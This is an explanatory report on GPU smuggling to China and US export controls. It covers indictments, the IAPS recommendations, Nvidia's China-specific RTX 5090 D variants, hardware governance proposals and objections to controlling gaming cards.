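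Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, identifies the company as EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others sent restricted servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents that named acceptable buyers and destinations. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024.

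The link to gaming cards comes from Connor (2026), who reported in the headline of *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*, on the technology site TweakTown, that both cards appear in the case. This is doubtful for the RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched in January 2025, after the alleged smuggling. Kovar does not mention either card in his account of the charges. He describes an order for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. An eight-card RTX 4090 server cost about $30,000, so these servers very probably contained data center GPUs. The indictment could still mention gaming cards in connection with other shipments, but unless its text confirms that, the case is not good evidence that anyone smuggles gaming cards in bulk.

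### What cases and listings reveal about volume

Indictments can establish smuggling routes and methods, but their dollar figures often overstate how many chips reached China. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme in which the company Hao Global and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That would buy 5,000 to 6,400 H100s at $25,000 to $31,000 each. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that reached China according to a plea deal in the case.

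The quantities in the two largest cases are also uncertain. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. The chips included B200s, H100s and H200s, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the Megaspeed case, the figure of 50,000 GPUs is the difference between the 136,000 the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia found at the company's sites, and nobody counted the missing chips in China.

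Other cases are much smaller. The US Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes 400 A100s allegedly exported by a Florida company. The company had "Realtor" in its name but never did any real estate business. New cases keep appearing. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 GPUs if each had eight.

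Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for export-controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers reported their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and the largest buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers instead of using such sites. Grunewald and Fist therefore treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

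There is even less evidence on gaming cards, but the trade is not necessarily small. Exporters can legally ship cards below the TPP threshold to most Chinese buyers, and faster cards look like ordinary retail goods. Investigators also have good reason to focus on servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The video of a factory converting RTX 5090s for server use is evidence that these cards reach China in some quantity. To estimate how many, a researcher would need shipments of known size or vendors who reveal how much they sell, which Epoch had for data center GPUs.

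## What the report recommended and what governments and firms have done

IAPS made eleven recommendations: five to BIS, two to Congress and other policymakers, and four to GPU makers. By late 2026, much had moved in the direction Grunewald advised. The fastest gaming cards had no official release in mainland China, BIS had a larger budget, and Nvidia was checking its Asian customers more strictly. But most of the new checks concern data center GPUs, and there is little sign that gaming cards prompted them.

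### Advice to BIS

Grunewald advised BIS to keep the distinction between data center and gaming GPUs for the time being. A purely technical definition would be better in principle, but chip designers can tune a product to fall just outside almost any definition, and he knew of no proposal that could prevent this. Nvidia had already done it with the A800 and H800. According to Export Compliance Daily, US officials said the 2023 performance density test would catch both chips. BIS also sought a better definition in 2023, when it asked the public how to describe more specifically which chips are not designed or marketed for data centers. It has kept the original wording since.

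That wording affects which cards would need a license. The RTX 5090 D, a version of the RTX 5090 for China, has a TPP of 4,750 and a chip area of about 750 square millimeters, so its performance density is 6.3. If BIS ended the exemption outright, the card would need an individual license because it exceeds the density limit of 5.92. So would the mid-range RTX 5070, which has a TPP of about 1,980 and a density of 7.5. The change would affect many cards that are of little use for training large models.

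IAPS also wanted BIS to monitor how many gaming cards reach China and whether anyone uses them for large AI workloads. BIS does not seem to have published such an assessment. Exporters must state quantities when they use the License Exception, but they do not have to notify BIS when they sell gaming cards below the 4,800 threshold. Those are the cards Nvidia officially sells in China, so the notices do not cover the main legal trade.

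The report also recommended refusing License Exceptions to listed entities and to organizations tied to them through ownership or partnerships. The exception already excluded sales that need a license because the buyer is a listed entity, so the advice mattered mostly for affiliates. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, though not to those entities' partners. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

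Grunewald recommended that BIS assess each future gaming card and refuse the exception if the card is highly suitable for large AI workloads. The RTX 5090 is the obvious candidate, with a third more memory than the RTX 4090 and 78% more memory bandwidth. Its absence from China is the result he wanted, but BIS has not said whether such an assessment led to it. The policy also does not cover cards with a total processing performance below 4,800, which need no exception however much memory they have.

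The last recommendation to BIS was to make robust due diligence a condition of the exception, since a handful of American companies dominate the market and could spot suspicious orders. The exception still requires only a purchase order and a notice with supporting documents. BIS has been stricter with other products. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) mainly concerns factories that make and package chips for other companies. The license policy for data center chips, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires Chinese customers to screen their own users and block unauthorized remote access.

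Grunewald had named foreign cloud services as another way for China to get compute. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule to restrict Chinese firms' remote access to AI servers, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole* (Haslam, 2026). Ten days later, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

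### The versions for China

Nvidia has made three slower versions of its top gaming cards for the Chinese market. They are a good test of Grunewald's warning about technical thresholds.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2022 | December 2023 | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Processor cores | 16,384 | 14,592 | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
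| TPP (approximate) | 5,285 | 4,710 | 6,700 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |

Nvidia switched off 11% of the cores in the RTX 4090 D, which brought the card 2% below the threshold. The RTX 5090 D kept all its cores and memory, but Nvidia reduced its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. That gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 1% below the threshold.

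Nvidia released the V2 after the April 2025 license requirement, which also covers memory bandwidth. Press reports at the time put the new limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut both the memory and the bandwidth by a quarter, leaving the V2's bandwidth 4% below that limit.

All three cards thus support the warning that designers will build up to whatever threshold BIS sets. A threshold can still be useful, since the cards are slower than they would otherwise have been. The bigger weakness is that limiting one feature does not limit the others. The RTX 5090 D lost 29% of its AI speed but kept its memory bandwidth, so it has the same ceiling as the full RTX 5090 when running an 8-billion-parameter model for a single user, about 112 tokens per second. The V2, which has less bandwidth, has a ceiling of 84. Limiting bandwidth as well as speed made it harder to design a card that satisfies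 the rule and is still good for AI.

The RTX 5090 D may have had further restrictions. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090D To Feature Restricted AI and Crypto-Mining Performance* relayed claims from the Chinese forum Chiphell that the card would lock its performance after three seconds of AI or cryptocurrency work. It also would not work alongside other cards, even under Linux, the operating system most AI developers use, though gamers would notice no difference. The earlier RTX 4090 D had no such restrictions, and Zuhair writes that people rebuilt those cards with slimmer coolers and put them in AI clusters.

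If these restrictions work as described, they are close to Grunewald's advice that GPU makers make gaming cards more clearly distinct from data center products. A training run lasts weeks, so practically all of it would run at the reduced speed. Without a second card, a developer would also have only 32 GB of GPU memory. But the claims come from a forum leak before the launch, and Nvidia's published specifications confirm only the lower AI speed.

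Software restrictions are also easier to undo than hardware limits, such as fewer cores or less memory. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta et al., 2024) reports that outsiders have already removed limits that Nvidia built into the RTX 4090's driver. Nvidia also has mixed incentives to restrict its gaming cards. IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some of them, which encourages companies to buy more expensive products. But Nvidia has no such products to protect in China, where it was shut out of the data center market in August 2026.

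### Limiting how many chips can work together

In its 2023 rule, BIS also asked for hardware that would prevent fast chips from being used in large numbers to train large models. It could then exempt chips with this hardware from the controls. BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips that exchange data quickly with one another but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. The chips would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof hardware.

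That limit would severely slow training split between groups. If two groups each trained a copy of the 34-billion-parameter model from the Tsinghua experiments, they would have to exchange their corrections after each step. The corrections take up 68 GB at 16-bit precision, so at 1 GB per second the exchange would take 68 seconds, four times as long as the step itself took on 64 RTX 4090s. Larger models would require exchanging more data.

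Three months after BIS asked, the research organization RAND published an 81-page reply, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. It discusses two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips, how an attacker might defeat them, and possible protections. One is the "fixed set", a group of chips that can work only with one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cautions that distributed training, in which separate clusters work on the same model, may weaken such limits. Developers could, for instance, have the clusters exchange corrections every few hundred steps.

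None of these mechanisms is ready for use. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among possible conditions for exports but warns that some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms and found that engineers had hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

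Fixed sets suit data center GPUs better than the gaming cards that Grunewald was worried about. Gaming cards have no separate links to other GPUs, so results travel through the same slot that games use to load images and other data. Limiting that slot to 1 gigabyte per second would spoil many games. Nvidia would instead have to make the card recognize AI work, which developers could try to disguise.

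### Advice to Congress

Grunewald wanted policymakers to clarify that BIS can and must restrict high-end gaming cards if it finds that exporting them threatens national security. Congress has since debated chip exports at length, but with a different emphasis. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over foreign ones, which would not settle whether gaming cards are a security risk. In *NVIDIA & AMD Could Be 'Forced' To Sell Their GPUs*, Wccftech interpreted the bill as applying only to AI chips but thought lawmakers could extend it to gaming cards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, links this bill and the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act to the part of the January 2026 BIS rule that protects the supply for US customers.

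IAPS also described BIS as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools, and urged Congress to approve the agency's request for $223 million in fiscal 2025, up from $191 million. Congress instead extended existing funding for the full year, which left BIS with about $191 million. For fiscal 2026 it approved about $235 million, an increase of 23% and slightly more than BIS had requested for fiscal 2025. Enforcement on gaming cards will have to compete for this money with enforcement on data center GPUs, where the known smuggling cases have been much larger.

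### What GPU makers and retailers have done

IAPS recommended that GPU makers void the warranties of gaming cards they suspect are in data centers in China or other countries of concern, and that they publicly refuse support, including software updates, to the organizations using those cards. Nvidia's driver license bans data center use, but the ban is a private contract term, not an export rule.

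The warranty proposal would probably achieve little on its own, because a workshop that moves the GPU to a new circuit board has already given up the warranty. Refusing updates could be more effective, since new AI software often needs recent drivers, but Nvidia would need to know where a card is and who is using it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that companies could enforce their terms of service with controls inside the chip, and mentions Nvidia's separate gaming and data center products in this context.

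Nvidia has gone further in following the advice to scrutinize buyers more closely, at least for AI chips. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the company had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy these chips, based on three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Nvidia tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan after pressure from Washington, and excluded companies can reapply if they make changes. It also sent inspectors and phoned customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official partners.

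These checks would miss much of the trade in gaming cards. Companies such as Asus and MSI buy GPUs from Nvidia, build the cards and sell them through distributors and shops, so someone collecting cards to send to China may never deal with Nvidia.

At the end of September 2026, the American retailer Micro Center began requiring buyers of an RTX 5090, or of a PC that contains one, to sign a declaration. TechSpot based its account on one customer, who had to show photo ID, let the shop scan his driver's license and promise that the PC would not leave the United States. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* that if someone else will use the product, the buyer must also name that person and say where it will be installed and what it is for. Other customers wrote online that the shop had refused to sell them a second card.

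The form has no field for the card's serial number, so investigators who found an RTX 5090 in a Chinese data center could not use the form to trace the card to its buyer. The form may still deter people who buy for smugglers, because they would have to give their names and sign a false statement.

The promise is also stricter than the law, which allows people to export the card to many allied countries without a license. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) found that the paperwork follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but that no federal rule appears to require it. The main measures therefore have quite different legal force:

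| Measure | Who must comply | Legally required? |
|---|---|---|
| License or cleared exception for an RTX 5090 going to mainland China | Exporters, including private individuals | Yes |
| User screening and laboratory tests under the January 2026 policy | Exporters of data center chips and their Chinese customers | Yes, as license conditions |
| Ban on data center use in the driver license | Users of Nvidia's gaming drivers | No, it is a contract term |
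| Nvidia's list of approved customers | Asian buyers of AI chips | Apparently not, though Washington pressed for stricter checks |
| Micro Center's ID check and declaration | Buyers of the RTX 5090 | Apparently not |

### Objections to controlling gaming cards

Nvidia argues that broad chip controls restrict ordinary technology without making anyone safer. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA responds to new US government restrictions on artificial intelligence*. He objected that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs worldwide and drive customers to other suppliers. The argument has some force for gaming cards, because almost everyone who buys one wants to play games or do small-scale work,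 and a single card adds nothing to China's ability to train a leading model.

The AI Diffusion rule exempted gaming GPUs, as TweakTown noted, and Grunewald's proposals would not restrict cards sold to gamers in the United States. Chinese gamers can buy the RTX 5090 D V2, which has all the cores of the full card. Micro Center does burden customers by requiring personal data to buy a graphics card, but the retailer seems to have chosen to do this itself. Nvidia's objection is strongest against ending the exemption outright, which IAPS also advised against.

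Some analysts think the controls help China's chip industry. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the restrictions on GPUs were at least as likely to have stimulated innovation in China as to have held it back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which gives that supplier money and experience. Gupta and colleagues add that better methods reduce the value of the controls, citing the Chinese company Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s that it could then import legally.

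IFP's *The H20 Problem* replies that Chinese firms would probably have developed powerful models much faster with full access to American chips. It quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments. Better methods also help developers with more chips, so they do not remove the American advantage. The disagreement is largely about what holds Chinese chipmakers back. Controls help them if they lack customers, but extra demand mostly raises prices if they lack manufacturing equipment. Gaming cards matter little either way, because IAPS expected a stockpile of them to provide at most a fifth as much compute as Chinese-made chips.

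A more practical objection is that nobody can police a product sold in shops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges the problem even for AI chips, which are portable, have many civilian uses and are made by the million each year. It proposes registering every chip at the factory and recording each change of owner. For gaming cards, that would mean tracking second-hand sales between individuals. TechSpot also asks what happens if a customer sells the PC years later or somebody steals it.

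Controls can still be worthwhile without stopping every card. One smuggled RTX 5090 makes no difference, because a stockpiler needs something like 100,000 cards to train even a GPT-4-class model in a reasonable time. If shops sold only one to each customer, the stockpiler would need 100,000 buyers and $700 million at October 2026 prices, plus whatever the buyers were paid. A stockpiler is more likely to place large orders with distributors, and there are far fewer distributors than customers. IAPS expected better policy and enforcement to cut the stockpile to about a third, which would still leave a great many cards in China.

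Others might object that watching first and restricting later is too slow. According to IFP, plans to control high-bandwidth memory, a component of data center GPUs, leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Buyers of gaming cards could do the same if BIS openly considered a tighter limit. Grunewald's approach avoids some of this risk, because BIS can refuse an exception for a new card before anyone in China can buy it. But Chinese buyers can still legally stockpile cards below the threshold while BIS decides whether to restrict them.
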